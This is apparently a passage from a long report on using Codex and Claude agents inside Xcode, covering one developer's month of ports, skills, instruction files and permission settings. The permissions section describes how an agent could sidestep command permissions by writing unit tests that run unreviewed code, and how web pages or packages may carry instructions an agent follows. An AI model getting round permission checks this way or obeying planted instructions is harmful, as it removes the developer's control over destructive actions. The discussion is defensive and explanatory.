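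Experience with human programmers gives the structural explanation some support. Bartlett says that UIKit pushes teams toward more elaborate designs, which are harder to write but easier to read because everyone knows where each kind of code belongs. He complains that people put SwiftUI code wherever is convenient. A model trained on such code could do the same. This would also be the easiest of the problems to correct, since a team can specify in its instruction file where the business logic should go.

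*Why Xcode's AI Writes Better SwiftUI*, by the maker of the open-source project swiftui-skills, argues to the contrary that Apple's documentation makes Xcode's AI better at SwiftUI, and that such context matters more than the quality of the model. The project takes these documents from a developer's copy of Xcode and packages them as skills for other agents. The argument compares SwiftUI written with and without Apple's guides, so an agent's SwiftUI could improve with the guides and still be worse than its UIKit. Troughton-Smith used Codex inside Xcode, where the guides were available, and still preferred its UIKit apps.

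Other favorable reports about SwiftUI also don't address his exact claim. OpenAI's guide recommends Codex for starting new SwiftUI apps, but OpenAI is the vendor, and the guide doesn't compare SwiftUI with UIKit. Itani's game worked after one repair, which shows that Codex could make a playable SwiftUI app but doesn't show that it could make a great one. The Xcode 27 user who noticed Codex's tendency to use the command line was building a SwiftUI iPhone app and a server for it, and reported being ten times more productive. This is the most enthusiastic report from a later version, and it suggests that any weakness agents had in SwiftUI did not prevent large gains. But the figure is the user's own estimate, and it compares working with and without Codex rather than SwiftUI with UIKit.

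A fair test would give one model the same specification many times, half for SwiftUI and half for UIKit, with the same tools and equally good documentation. Developers who know both frameworks could then rate the finished apps without knowing which framework each used, and separately review the code. Counting failed builds would also be useful. If syntax is the main trouble, the SwiftUI runs should have more failed builds but end with apps of similar quality.

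Checking the other explanations would require variations on the test. If the cause is the amount of training data, agents should do fairly well with SwiftUI features from 2019 and struggle with recent additions to UIKit, such as the `updateProperties()` method from 2025. If the cause is stale examples, naming the right feature in the prompt should remove most of the errors, as it did for Eidhof. To test the effect of structure, one could add a rule that keeps business logic out of the screen code and see how much of the gap remains.

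Troughton-Smith concluded that Apple might never have released SwiftUI if agents like these had existed six or seven years earlier. Bartlett later acted on a similar idea at Granola, which makes a meeting-notes app. *My Secret Plot to Kill SwiftUI* (Bartlett, 2026) describes how he moved the architecture of the iPhone app from SwiftUI to UIKit in a week, using agents to plan the steps, write the code and check the result. He estimates that such a migration used to take years. He made the move mainly because SwiftUI scrolled less smoothly on weak devices and because the designers wanted a recording panel that collapsed into a bar and stayed in place as the user moved through the app, which was much easier to build in UIKit.

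The migration shows that agents can make it easy to change frameworks, but it is not evidence that they write better UIKit than SwiftUI. Bartlett used UIKit for navigation and rebuilt the chat screen, but his plan kept SwiftUI for the app's other views because it was simple and quick to revise.

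## A month of daily use, February 2026

On the day Apple announced Xcode 26.3, Steve Troughton-Smith refused to use Codex on any of his existing apps. He then spent most of February giving it one task after another, and published a long account of the results on 1 March. MacStories' *A Developer’s Month with OpenAI’s Codex* called it an "eye-opening" story.

Troughton-Smith had already used ChatGPT to help move his apps, over 100,000 lines of code, from Objective-C to Swift, but he had paid little attention to coding agents until Apple put two of them into Xcode. He made two small apps in Xcode in the first week, then switched to OpenAI's separate Codex app for the Mac and did almost everything else in that.

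### Two prototypes in Xcode

He started with new apps, which had no existing code to damage. He listed his preferences in a short file, CodingStyle.md. Codex was to use UIKit instead of SwiftUI, avoid Auto Layout (Apple's system of layout rules) and the files that Xcode's visual editor produces, and support Mac Catalyst, which lets iPad apps run on the Mac. Whenever Codex made a choice he disagreed with, he added a line to the file.

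He also gave Codex the minimal project template from which he starts all his apps. The template configures the project's settings in advance, so Codex had less need to change them. It also makes the compiler treat warnings as errors, so any warning makes the build fail and the agent cannot overlook it.

The first app was the timeline from his early posts. After an hour or two of work, it could save data, print, export a PDF and let the user select items by dragging, and it ran on both the iPad and the Mac. He read the code and found it organized much as he would have done it himself, probably partly because of the style file.

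Next he tested Codex on a less standard interface by having it make a pixel drawing app. The app has layers, shape tools, floating palettes in Liquid Glass and a canvas that the user can move and zoom. The canvas has to stay centered between two palettes, and Troughton-Smith thought the scrolling code for this would have been a nightmare to work out alone. Codex needed coaching to get it right. He left the rest of the interface plain because he was mainly interested in the mechanics.

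The two prototypes probably came from an older model than the later projects. He describes the month as a test of Codex 5.3, but in a 19 February post that Tsai quotes, he complained that the Codex bundled with Xcode still used gpt-5.2-codex. Apple updated it the next day with the second release candidate.

### SameGame and the move to the Codex app

For a harder test, Troughton-Smith chose SameGame, his version of a puzzle in which the player clears groups of matching pieces. He used a ten-year-old copy of the code, written in Objective-C, with outdated audio functions and a defunct analytics service. He needed a copy that old because he had since rewritten the game in Swift himself, which also let him compare Codex's conversion with his own.

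He switched to the Codex app before he began, because he wanted the agent to make more drastic changes to the project's folders. He effectively never went back to Codex in Xcode.

He used a single prompt of a few sentences to ask for a complete "1:1" conversion to modern Swift in his coding style, with no Objective-C left. He updated a few old project settings by hand, including the minimum iOS version. Codex turned 5,400 lines of Objective-C into 2,900 lines of Swift. The game built and ran the first time, and the sound, the rules and an animated settings screen all still worked.

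A faithful conversion from Objective-C to Swift should come out shorter, because Objective-C normally requires a separate header file for each class and Swift does not. The 46% reduction in length is therefore weaker evidence of quality than the fact that the game worked at the first attempt.

9to5Mac cited the conversion as an example of the favorable response to coding agents in Xcode. Troughton-Smith said he had already left Xcode when he did it, so the result is evidence for Codex but not for Apple's integration.

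At least one other developer, a regular Cursor user, had trouble with project structure inside Xcode. In the MacRumors forum thread *why is xcode still so rubbish*, the developer describes trying Claude in Xcode for a new Mac app. Claude kept creating new files when it should have updated old ones, and the developer's attempts to repair the project by hand made things worse. The developer blamed the integration, particularly the project file's separate record of the project's contents. Xcode's tools keep that record up to date, but they cannot stop an agent from creating unnecessary files.

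### Ports to other systems

A year earlier, ChatGPT's agent feature had failed to port SameGame to Android. Codex asked some broad questions before starting. The early builds opened with some of the right graphics, but the buttons, menus and game logic did not work. Troughton-Smith worked through the faults one by one, telling Codex to refer back to the iOS code at every step. After two sessions he had a complete copy that ran on Android versions back to 5.0, which is more than a decade old. He put it on Google Play, seeing no risk in releasing a free experiment without advertising or tracking.

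More ports followed over the next two weeks, all of them outside Xcode.

| Port | What Codex had to work from | Time he reports | State on 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| SameGame to Android | The new Swift version | Two sessions | On Google Play |
| A capture-the-flag game from Unity to SpriteKit, Apple's 2D game framework | His twelve-year-old Unity project | One night after the first working version | Test build released |
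| Lights Off, a puzzle game, to Android | The current iOS app and an abandoned Android version | An evening and a morning | On Google Play |
| Pastel, a color palette app, to Windows | The 70,000-line iOS app and his own Windows mockup | Part of the third week | Unfinished, with a public test version |
| Lights Off to Windows 11 | The iOS, Android and Windows Phone versions | An evening and a morning | On its way to the Microsoft Store |
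| SameGame to Windows 11 | The Windows Phone version | Not given | Just begun |

MacStories summed this up as rewriting "a bunch of his apps" and shipping versions for Windows and Android, which slightly overstates the Windows work. The Windows test version of Pastel does not save the user's palettes to disk, so the most important test of the port, whether it keeps people's data safe, was still to come.

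The Android port of Lights Off is the easiest to follow, because Troughton-Smith published his side of the conversation on GitHub as *Lights Off iOS -> Android* (2026). In the first prompt, he asks Codex to modernize an Android project he had last touched "in the stone age", correct its bad design patterns and keep it in Java. He tells Codex that the modern iOS app is in a folder named "reference".

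Codex needed more guidance where the iOS app gave it nothing to copy. He wanted the game to follow Material Design, Google's visual style for Android, but found that Google seemed to apply the style differently in each of its apps. He wrote none of the code, but he had to steer Codex through the controls and sent screenshots when he could not explain a problem in words.

### Coppice

Troughton-Smith's main job that month was Coppice, a mind-mapping app of about 70,000 lines. Its original developer, Martin Pilkington, had entrusted it to him before dying of cancer in 2025. Troughton-Smith wanted to update it for macOS 26 and get it onto the App Store by the first anniversary of Pilkington's death.

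He used Codex very differently on Coppice, which had bugs deep in its data storage and text layout code. He thought they could have stumped him for quite a while, but Codex read the project and directed him to the problems within seconds. Even after weeks of working on the app, he could not have found them as directly himself. He discussed the fixes with Codex but wrote every one by hand, including the move to the newer version of Apple's text system. He met his deadline and gave Codex much of the credit.

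An agent that only reads code cannot change every file in a project, which was the danger that had alarmed Troughton-Smith on the first day. A wrong diagnosis also does little harm, because the developer looks at the code before changing it. But the work on Coppice doesn't show whether Codex could have made the repairs, because he never let it try. He wanted to keep a carefully handmade code base as it was, and given its history, his reasons may have been partly personal.

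After the release he asked Codex to create sample Coppice documents, although it had no description of the format. The first one worked, but its layout was messy. With some instruction Codex produced tidier documents, including some that stress-tested the layout code, and it recreated another from a screenshot. He also had it write down what it had learned about the format for future models.

### What the month cost

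Troughton-Smith paid nothing beyond the $20 a month he already spent on ChatGPT Plus. The timeline app used 7% of his usage limit. He used Codex every day for three weeks without reaching the five-hour or weekly limit.

However, OpenAI had temporarily doubled the limits to promote Codex, and the offer was due to end on 2 April. He thought that without it he would have run out every week and had to buy credits $40 at a time or move to the $200 plan, and he did not intend to do either. If the 7% refers to the doubled weekly allowance, a similar prototype would normally take about 14%, so the ordinary plan would cover about seven a week, though the ports evidently used much more than a prototype.

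David Gewirtz, a writer for ZDNET, fared worse on the same plan in an earlier test. OpenAI cut him off three times in his first 12 to 15 hours with Codex, according to Briefly's *10 ChatGPT Codex secrets I only learned after 60 hours*. In *a month of codex cli with chatgpt plus*, another developer describes converting hobby projects to Go and then starting two iOS apps. They mostly used the "high" thinking level for planning and "medium" for writing the code. Using "medium" should also make an allowance last longer, because the model uses fewer tokens when it thinks less.

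### Gewirtz's two days in Xcode

Gewirtz is also the developer of the sewing-pattern manager from the first week. The app makes the text on pattern envelopes searchable, and he trained it to ignore the barcodes. He dictated most of his prompts with a program called Wispr Flow.

AllMind's *I built an iOS app in just two days thanks to AI*, a summary for investors of Gewirtz's ZDNET article, reports that the project had 116 files and 32,381 lines of code after 52,947 insertions and 10,626 deletions. These numbers are a poor guide to how much the agent wrote. The insertions exceed the deletions by 42,321, about 10,000 more than all the code in the app, so they must include something other than code, perhaps blank lines, settings or documentation. The total also includes whatever Gewirtz kept of the filament app he had started from.

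Agents working in the background got stuck, used up tokens and held up the two-day project for 3 hours and 19 minutes. Gewirtz responded with a temporary rule against background tasks, which are supposed to save time by letting agents do several things at once. Trend Hunter concluded that developers need better ways to see and manage what their agents are doing.

The app was also not ready for release after two days. In April, ZDNET published another article by Gewirtz, about building the filament and sewing apps with his voice and a mouse. Both apps were still in development, according to Briefly's *I built two apps with just my voice and a mouse*. Gewirtz argued that programs like Xcode were becoming obsolete because developers now instruct an AI instead of editing and debugging code themselves.

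### An existing app as a specification

Gewirtz reused an old app's code, while Troughton-Smith mostly used old apps as descriptions of what the new ones should do. He considered a hand-coded original as detailed as any specification. The code of a finished puzzle game defines how the score grows, what happens when no moves remain and where each button leads, nearly all of which a prompt of a few sentences leaves open. He could also check the result easily by running both versions, then tell Codex where they differed.

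This check is weaker when one port is made from another. Codex made the Android version of SameGame from its own Swift conversion, so it could have copied a mistake in that conversion as if it were part of the design. Troughton-Smith knew the game well and still had the original, which would have helped him notice such a mistake.

Every app he released that month using Codex's code was a port. His new apps, which by the end included a soundboard, a storyboarding app and a piano that records onto sheet music, remained prototypes. He may have had no time or wish to finish them. But a new app also requires the developer to make all the decisions that, for a port, were already made in the original.

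Verwer argued similarly in iOS Dev Weekly on 13 February that a short prompt cannot contain enough detail for reliable software, especially about errors and unusual cases. Some agents ask when they notice an ambiguity, but he thought it much better to write a specification first. He recommended a technique from a workshop by the developer Peter Steinberger, in which the developer uses two separate model conversations to look for holes in the specification and try to fix them before any coding starts. The developer still has to read the feedback and make the decisions.

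Prompting an agent can involve a lot of writing. Birchler (2026), in *Software authorship*, quotes Lex Friedman as saying that his first prompt to Claude for his game The Universe, Controlled was about 1,000 words long and covered only a very limited part of the game. Tens of thousands of words followed. In October, with much better models than Troughton-Smith had in February, Birchler concluded that agents' ability to create software without significant human involvement was still "close to zero". Dictating long prompts, as Gewirtz did, is less tiring, but someone still has to know what to ask for.

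Troughton-Smith's experience writing Android and Windows apps also helped him recognize a wrong control or a badly arranged screen and know what to ask for instead. A developer who knew only iOS could give Codex the same reference folder and get a port that worked but felt foreign to Android users.

### Why he stopped reading the code

In the first days Troughton-Smith looked through some of Codex's code. He soon decided that reviewing it gained him nothing, since Codex could replace a thousand lines in a moment, and eventually he just trusted it. Paul Haddad had worried about drifting into this habit, but Troughton-Smith adopted it deliberately. He acknowledged, though, that he nearly always had an original for Codex to follow.

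This is a reasonable choice for SameGame and Lights Off, which are small games without user accounts. A player would notice most bugs, and even a serious one would do little harm. It would be much riskier for an app that stores documents or handles payments, where a bug may stay hidden until someone loses data. 9to5Mac warned that developers who use agents still need to understand their own code, particularly in apps for the public.

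Reading the code can also lead to a less favorable verdict. The Hacker News user ChrisMarshallNY had been using a language model since February to rewrite his own app, so he too was working from a finished product. In June he reported that the new app was very complete in its functions. The server had taken about a month, compared with over seven months originally, and he called its PHP code great. But he was about to spend several days rewriting a Swift view controller, the code that manages a screen in UIKit. It worked, so he would have accepted it if he had judged it only by running it, as Troughton-Smith came to do, but he found the code "awful" and could not bear to leave it in his app.

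The disagreement matters more when an app exists in several versions. Troughton-Smith had concluded that agents would make cross-platform frameworks, which let developers write an app once for several systems, obsolete. A commenter on Tsai's blog objected that separate native versions mean more code to review, while a framework such as Google's Flutter would leave only one code base. The objection hardly applies to a developer who no longer reads the code, but even he has to add every new Lights Off feature to the Android and Windows versions and test it on each.

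## Configuring the agents: versions, skills and instruction files

Steve Troughton-Smith needed only a short style file. Developers who already used agents in the terminal had more to configure, because Xcode runs its own copy of each agent with its own settings. Skills, default models and MCP servers (programs that offer an agent extra tools) set up for Claude Code or the stand-alone Codex do not carry over.

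Jordan Morgan relies on an instruction file in each project, a collection of skills and several MCP servers. In *Agentic Coding in Xcode 26.3 with Claude Code and Codex*, he writes that if Xcode had lacked any one of these, he would have had no reason to use it. When he tried Codex in Xcode, his skills did not appear at first, which made sense to him once he thought of Xcode's Codex as a fresh installation. His instruction files needed no work because they belong to the project, not to the agent's settings.

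The separation was not obvious to everyone at Apple either. In the forum thread *Xcode Intelligence not accessing Claude config (mcp-servers)*, a developer complained that Claude Agent ignored the servers in Claude's usual configuration file. The first Apple employee to reply suspected file permissions or environment variables. A second reply explained that Claude Agent in Xcode reads a different file in its own folder.

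### Where the settings are

Xcode keeps the agents' files in `~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant`. Apple's *Extending and customizing agents* notes that the configuration there affects agents only when Xcode launches them. The table gives paths inside that folder.

| Path | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `Agents/Versions/26.3/` | The agent programs, `codex` and `claude`, that Xcode 26.3 runs |
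| `codex/config.toml` | Codex's default model and MCP servers, with some notes from Apple |
| `codex/skills/` | Skills for Codex |
| `ClaudeAgentConfig/.claude` or `.claude.json` | MCP servers for Claude Agent, listed by project |
| `ClaudeAgentConfig/skills/` | Skills for Claude Agent |
| `ClaudeAgentConfig/commands/` | The developer's own commands for Claude Agent |
| `ClaudeAgentConfig/debug/latest` | A log for finding out why something did not load |

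Published guides give different names for the Claude file, so developers may want to check the folder before creating a new one. Morgan compared Apple's Codex `config.toml` with his own and found that Apple's contains notes on Liquid Glass and the framework for Apple's on-device language model. Overwriting Apple's file with a copy from the terminal would delete those notes, so adding entries to it is safer.

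### Jabrayilov's guide

Majid Jabrayilov published *Agentic coding in Xcode*, a short setup guide, on his blog Swift with Majid on 10 February 2026, a week after the first release candidate. He assumes readers know what Codex and Claude Code are and subscribe to one of them.

A developer first activates the agent. For Codex, the developer opens Xcode's settings and goes to Intelligence > OpenAI > Codex. Claude has a similar settings page. According to Apple's *Setting up coding intelligence*, the developer clicks Get next to the agent, then Install, and signs in from the Account row.

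The second step replaces the agent that came with Xcode. Jabrayilov found the bundled versions "a bit outdated" after only a week. He recommends installing Codex with Homebrew, a tool for installing software from the terminal, and then running this command:

```
ln -sf $(which codex) ~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/Agents/Versions/26.3/codex
```

The part in parentheses finds the copy of Codex that the terminal uses. The rest replaces Xcode's copy with a symbolic link, a small file that points to the terminal's copy, so Xcode runs the newer program the next time it starts Codex. When Homebrew later updates Codex, Xcode should get the update too, which wouldn't happen if the program were copied instead. The command for Claude is the same, with `claude` in both places.

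Jabrayilov suggests doing the same with skills, by keeping one set and linking Xcode's two skills folders to it. His examples of useful skills are a document on how data should move through an app's features and one on building animations. The link has to replace any existing `skills` folder. Otherwise, the command puts the link inside that folder, and the agent may not find anything.

Linking would also solve Morgan's main complaint. He had copied his skills into Xcode's folder and had to make every change to a skill in three places. He wanted agent makers to agree on an open standard, and they have moved some way toward one. In June, Antoine van der Lee wrote on his blog, SwiftLee, that many popular agent tools look for skills in a shared folder, `~/.agents/`.

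The last step covers the configuration files, where a developer can choose a different default model or add MCP servers. Apple's documentation still gives the same two main folders, so the advice on skills and settings still applies, but the linking commands are outdated because their path contains the number 26.3.

### Why the bundled models fell behind

An outdated agent program can mean an outdated model. Fatbobman (2026), in *Xcode 26.3 + Claude Agent*, reports that the release candidate contained version 2.1.14 of Claude's program, paired with the model Opus 4.5, although Anthropic had already released version 2.1.32 with Opus 4.6. Fatbobman put the newer program in Xcode's folder, chose Opus in the settings and asked the model which version it was. The reply was 4.6. Models can be wrong about their own version, but the answer is plausible because the program and the model usually come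 as a pair.

Codex had the same problem until the second release candidate made GPT-5.3-Codex available. In a post that Tsai quotes, Troughton-Smith guessed that Apple had delayed the final version for this reason. He also thought it showed how Apple might handle new models in future. Developers would then have had to wait for a release of Xcode to get each new model.

Apple said in its video about the release that the agents "update automatically". By May, Xcode listed Codex as a separate component with its own version number, and developers could update it without installing a new version of Xcode.

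After OpenAI stopped supporting GPT-5.2-Codex for people who signed in with a ChatGPT account, a developer using Xcode 26.3 got an error. The official reply in *关于在Xcode26.3上使用codeX*, a Chinese-language thread on Apple's forum, was to choose GPT-5.3-Codex or later in the settings, or to move to Xcode 26.4. On 8 May, Codex stopped working in Xcode 26.3 altogether, according to Apple's notice *Please upgrade Xcode to continue using Codex*.

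Two developers reported sign-in failures after updating Codex. In *Xcode won't sign into ChatGPT Codex account anymore*, a developer on Xcode 26.4.1 could not sign in after updating Codex through Xcode. The browser reported success every time, but Xcode never registered it. Apple could not reproduce the fault and suspected the developer's configuration. In *Xcode Codex sign-in fails after updating OpenAI component*, another developer described the same problem in Xcode 26.5. Codex worked for that developer in the terminal and in the Codex app, which points to Xcode's handling of the login. It also shows why a second copy of the agent outside Xcode is useful.

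### MCP servers that do not start

MCP servers caused more trouble than skills. For Claude Agent, developers list each server under a project's path in the configuration file. Fatbobman connected a tool for processing email this way. Apple Text's *Xcode Integration* uses an asterisk instead of the path, which makes the server available in every project.

The usual problem is that Xcode starts its agents without the developer's terminal settings, including PATH, the list of folders in which the system looks for programs. Many server entries begin with the bare command `npx`, which the terminal finds through PATH. In Xcode such an entry fails without any message, according to Axiom's *Xcode Integration*, the setup guide for a collection of skills and tools. The developer can fix this by writing out the full location of `npx` and also adding a PATH to the entry, since the server may start other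 programs. The developer then has to restart Xcode, which reads the configuration file only at launch. Typing `/context` in the agent's panel shows whether the server has loaded.

Morgan foresaw a different problem with Codex. One of his servers, from the hosted database service Supabase, lets an agent answer questions such as which basketball drills a particular user has saved. The server requires a login, so in the terminal he would run `codex mcp login supabase` before starting a session. He can't do that in Xcode, where Codex runs only inside a session. He thought the server might work anyway but had not tried it.

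The Apple forum post *MCP servers don't start in Codex (Xcode 26.3)* suggests that logins are only part of the problem. A developer describes listing two servers in a Codex file inside the project, one for the note-taking service Notion and one for XcodeBuildMCP. Xcode often loaded neither and offered only its own tools. In some sessions the servers appeared, then disappeared after a restart. XcodeBuildMCP runs on the developer's Mac and needs no account, so a missing login cannot explain why it failed to load.

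The developer also had the impression that Xcode rewrote the `config.toml` in its own folder, which would erase any servers added there. Yet Apple's *Coding intelligence*, a set of forum answers from February, recommends that folder for adding servers. Keeping a copy of the entries elsewhere would guard against losing them.

### Skills by van der Lee and Hudson

Jabrayilov urged his readers to install two skills by van der Lee, one for SwiftUI and one for Swift's concurrency features, which let an app do several things at once. Van der Lee, who wrote the SwiftUI skill with Omar Elsayed, introduces it in SwiftLee's *SwiftUI Agent Skill* by describing a mistake that he says agents make "over and over again".

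The mistake concerns `onChange()`, which runs some code whenever a value changes. Suppose an app has to start a new search whenever the user edits the search text. Agents tend to write this:

```swift
.onChange(of: searchText) { newText in
    search(for: newText)
}
```

Apple replaced this form in 2023. The current one passes along both the old value and the new value, or neither:

```swift
.onChange(of: searchText) { oldText, newText in
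    search(for: newText)
}
```

Van der Lee's rule is never to use the one-parameter version. An agent is unlikely to discover this by itself, because the old form still compiles and at most produces a warning. Xcode's tool for reading the build log leaves out warnings unless the agent asks for them.

Many developers had added this rule to their instruction files by hand. But an instruction file that collects every such rule soon becomes long, and the agent reads it for every task. A skill avoids this by splitting the material into separate files on subjects such as lists, animation or performance. The agent first reads a short main file, `SKILL.md`, which points to the others, and then opens only the ones it needs. Van der Lee's page listed 11 of these files in February and 16 in September, when SwiftLee announced version 5.0.0, with guidance for Xcode 27.

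He finds the skill especially useful for reviewing existing code. When he ran it on one of his own apps, the agent found two faults that would not stop the app from building: a scrolling area inside another, which can make gestures behave oddly, and several pieces of code that all updated the same selection.

Paul Hudson, who runs the tutorial site Hacking with Swift, began writing skills because of the same complaint. In December 2025, he posted that he had received four requests in four days for advice on AI-generated Swift, so he wrote an article listing code to watch out for. Readers wanted it as an instruction file, and he published one on GitHub as *SwiftAgents*. He released a SwiftUI skill, SwiftUI Pro, in March 2026.

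MartianCraft's *How Senior iOS Engineers Are Using AI* (2026) quotes his explanation of why agents need the help. He blames the shortage of Swift in models' training data and how quickly Swift and SwiftUI change, and says the tools struggle with Swift's concurrency "as much as everyone else".

One of Hudson's rules corrects a more serious fault than an outdated function. Models sometimes make a picture or text tappable by attaching `onTapGesture()` instead of making it a `Button`. The result can look and behave like a button for most people. But Hudson warns in *SwiftUI Agent Skill* that models sometimes make buttons invisible to VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, so a blind user may never learn that the button exists. An agent would not notice this from a successful build or a preview, and most developers would not notice it in the simulator.

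Other rules replace old functions with new ones. daily.dev's *What to fix in AI-generated Swift code*, a summary of the original article, mentions `foregroundColor()` and `NavigationView`, two parts of SwiftUI that Apple has since superseded. According to the excerpt in *AI Agent Coding Skills* (2026), the skill turns such rules into a procedure in which the agent checks for deprecated functions first, then goes through the views, data flow and navigation. Hudson also tells it to report only genuine problems and not to "nitpick or invent issues".

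Installing a skill for an agent in the terminal takes one command. For Claude inside Xcode, daily.dev's *How to install and use AI agent skills in Xcode* describes a manual setup, which is consistent with Xcode and the terminal using separate folders.

When Hudson's skill came out, someone asked van der Lee whether it complemented his own. In SwiftLee's *A 9-Step Framework for Choosing the Right Agent Skill*, he answers that developers should install only one skill per subject, because an agent with two might load both, which uses up tokens and gives it mixed advice. He recommends trying each alone and keeping the better one. He also warns that some skills impose their author's favorite architecture, and that a skill nobody updates will eventually teach agents the outdated habits it was meant to prevent.

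### Do skills improve the results?

Van der Lee and Hudson both have long experience with Swift, but neither published a comparison of agents with and without his skill. The maker of another collection, *iOS Agent Skills*, ran the closest comparison for Apple's platforms, giving the same models the same tasks with and without each skill. The judge did not know which results had used the skill.

The benefit of the skill on structuring SwiftUI apps depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the version with the skill won all 21 comparisons. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it won 9 and tied 15, and with GPT-5.4 it won 5, tied 17 and lost 1. Users of Claude and Codex, the two agents that came with Xcode 26.3, would therefore have seen little difference most of the time. Even these results may overstate the benefit, because the maker of the skills also chose the tests and could easily have rewarded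 exactly what the skills recommend.

Independent tests of skills for other kinds of programming give mixed results. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, measured gains of 17.6 to 25.4 percentage points for ten models on the SkillsBench benchmark. But *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues, who compared runs with and without skills on 49 software tasks. The skills affected how the agents worked, but the share of tasks they completed barely changed.

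How well a skill suits the task may account for much of the difference. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang, 2026) tested 31 public skills for web development on 1,000 tasks. It compared each skill with irrelevant text of the same length, to separate the value of the advice from the effect of a longer prompt. A skill that ranked well with one model often did not with another, and the harm from skills fell mostly on easy early tasks. In the skills that helped, rules about what to avoid did more good than long examples. The rules about `onChange()` and `onTapGesture()` are also about what to avoid.

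A study by Jiang and colleagues, which *Agent Skill Evolution* also cites, found that skills worked by giving the agent a procedure to follow in 65.7% of cases and by giving it knowledge in only 4.5%. That is less encouraging for skills that mainly supply facts. Apple's platforms may be an exception, because a model's training doesn't cover frameworks released later. There is good reason to expect more from a skill about this year's SwiftUI than from one about general programming practice, but nobody seems to have measured this.

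Developers can test a skill themselves by giving the agent the same task with and without it, starting from the same code, and comparing the changes. A few tasks from the project's own history would be more informative than any of the published scores.

### A short instruction file for a SwiftUI app

Hudson asks contributors to his skill not to repeat what models already know, because it costs tokens and brings no benefit. The same test works for an instruction file. Here is one for an imaginary recipe app:

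```markdown
# Recipes

A SwiftUI app for iPhone. It must run on iOS 18 and later.

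## Building
- Inside Xcode, read files, build and test with Xcode's tools.
- In the terminal, use the scheme "Recipes" and the simulator "iPhone 17".
- After a successful build, check the log for warnings.

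## Code
- Never use onChange() with one parameter. Use two or none.
- Use Button for anything the user can tap, never onTapGesture().
- Keep calculations and rules in the Model folder, out of the views.

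## Limits
- Change only the files that the task requires.
- Ask before adding a package or changing project settings.
```

The line about iOS 18 matters because much of the ready-made advice is written for newer systems. Hudson's instruction file is for iOS 26 and later, and he tells people who support older versions to adjust it. *Agent guide for Swift and SwiftUI*, the instruction file of another project that targets iOS 26, includes a note that this version "definitely exists". The note can be useful because Apple went straight from iOS 18 to iOS 26, and a model trained before the change might treat the number as a typo.

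The first build rule addresses Gui Rambo's complaint that agents forget they are inside Xcode. The second gives an agent in the terminal the exact names it needs, which was enough to speed up the agents in Sentry's trials. These names have to match the developer's own project and simulators. The rule about warnings should reveal any use of the old form of `onChange()`, even if the agent overlooks the rule against it.

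Keeping calculations out of the views addresses Rambo's other complaint, about SwiftUI code that mixes the app's logic with its screens. Troughton-Smith was alarmed early on when an agent changed every file, and the limits at the end are for anyone who shares that concern.

Codex looks for this text in AGENTS.md, and Claude looks for it in CLAUDE.md. A team that uses both can make one file a symbolic link to the other, so the two never differ.

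Fatbobman needed a more elaborate setup because he often moved between Claude Agent in Xcode and Claude Code in the terminal, which build the app differently. In his CLAUDE.md, he tells the agent to check the environment variable `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR`. If its value contains `Xcode/CodingAssistant`, the agent is running inside Xcode and reads a second file with instructions for Xcode's tools. Otherwise, it reads a file for the terminal.

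The Xcode file also deals with a weakness of the build tool, which always uses the active scheme. Fatbobman's app has several Swift packages, each with its own scheme, so an agent could edit one package and then successfully build another without checking its change. He therefore has the agent check which package it is editing and remind him to switch schemes if necessary.

An agent can still ignore any of these rules. In November, van der Lee argued in *Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex Hooks Explained* (2026) that instructions are not enough and recommended hooks, which are scripts that run automatically before or after an agent acts. For example, a hook can build the project after every edit without relying on the agent to do it. But according to Axiom, Claude Agent in Xcode does not support hooks. The nearest substitute there is the setting in Troughton-Smith's project template that treats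 warnings as errors, which should also catch the old `onChange()`.

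## Permissions, progress and review, late February to May 2026

A permission is firmer than a rule in an instruction file, because Xcode stops and prompts the developer when an agent tries to run a command that the developer has not allowed. Apple added this control in the second release candidate of Xcode 26.3, on 20 February, but did not point it out as new, and Tsai noticed it by comparing the two sets of release notes. The final version followed on 26 February, according to iClarified's *Apple Releases Xcode 26.3 With Autonomous AI Agents, Claude 4.6 Support* (2026).

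### Commands, tools and the project's own code

Xcode includes tools that agents may use without asking. According to the August version of Apple's documentation, developers can change what agents may do under Permissions in the Intelligence settings. They can add or remove terminal commands under Allowed Commands, but for the second list, Allowed Tools, the documentation only explains how to remove entries. Anything a developer has approved during a conversation also appears in these lists. Since a hasty approval can last for months, the lists are worth checking occasionally.

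Developers make most of the decisions about access and permissions, although AppleInsider's *Xcode with vibecoding AI agents to help build apps is now available* credits Apple with "tight control over AI access and permissions". An Apple engineer was frank about the limits in the forum thread *Agentic Coding and Privacy*. A developer who wanted to use Claude Agent had asked whether the phrase "arbitrary code execution" in Apple's privacy statement referred to a backdoor, and whether Xcode could always prompt before running any code.

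The engineer distinguished command-line tools, which permissions cover, from the project's own code. A developer can block all command-line tools, but the engineer warned that a surprising amount of the agents' power comes from running these tools on information stored on the Mac.

Permissions restrict the project's own code much less. An agent writes code into the project and then runs the unit tests, which execute that code, possibly before the developer has read it. The engineer saw "no getting around" this. An agent barred from using the terminal's delete command could in principle write a test that deletes a file.

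The engineer therefore advised developers to make sure they trust the sources an agent reads, because a web page or downloaded package can contain instructions that the agent might follow. The engineer also advised against giving the app more privileges than it needs. Xcode will not start an agent if Xcode itself is running with highly elevated privileges. For a first try, the engineer suggested a new project in a clean environment.

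The developer replied that this sounded "a lot less scary". That seems generous, since the engineer had just confirmed that agents run code nobody has checked. Companies that don't want the risk can turn off the coding assistant on the Macs they manage, using a setting Apple documents for administrators.

In June, members of the Xcode team said in Apple's *Coding Intelligence for Beginners Group Lab*, an online question session, that Xcode requests permission by default because some tools can move or delete files. Developers who find the requests disruptive can choose to always allow a tool. Too many requests can also make this safeguard less effective, because people start approving them without reading. Xcode 27 has an optional mode that directly controls agents' access to files. Agents outside Xcode need separate approval to connect.

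One user of the first full release of Xcode 27 later reported on Apple's forum that, after less than a day, Xcode began to crash whenever Claude needed permission to run a terminal command. The user said each restart used many tokens. Adding the commands to the allowed list in advance might have avoided the crashes, but Claude would then have run those commands without asking.

### A folder denied by accident

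macOS has permissions of its own. It asks the user before a program can read certain folders, including Desktop, Documents and Downloads. This caught out at least one developer about two weeks before Xcode's permissions arrived.

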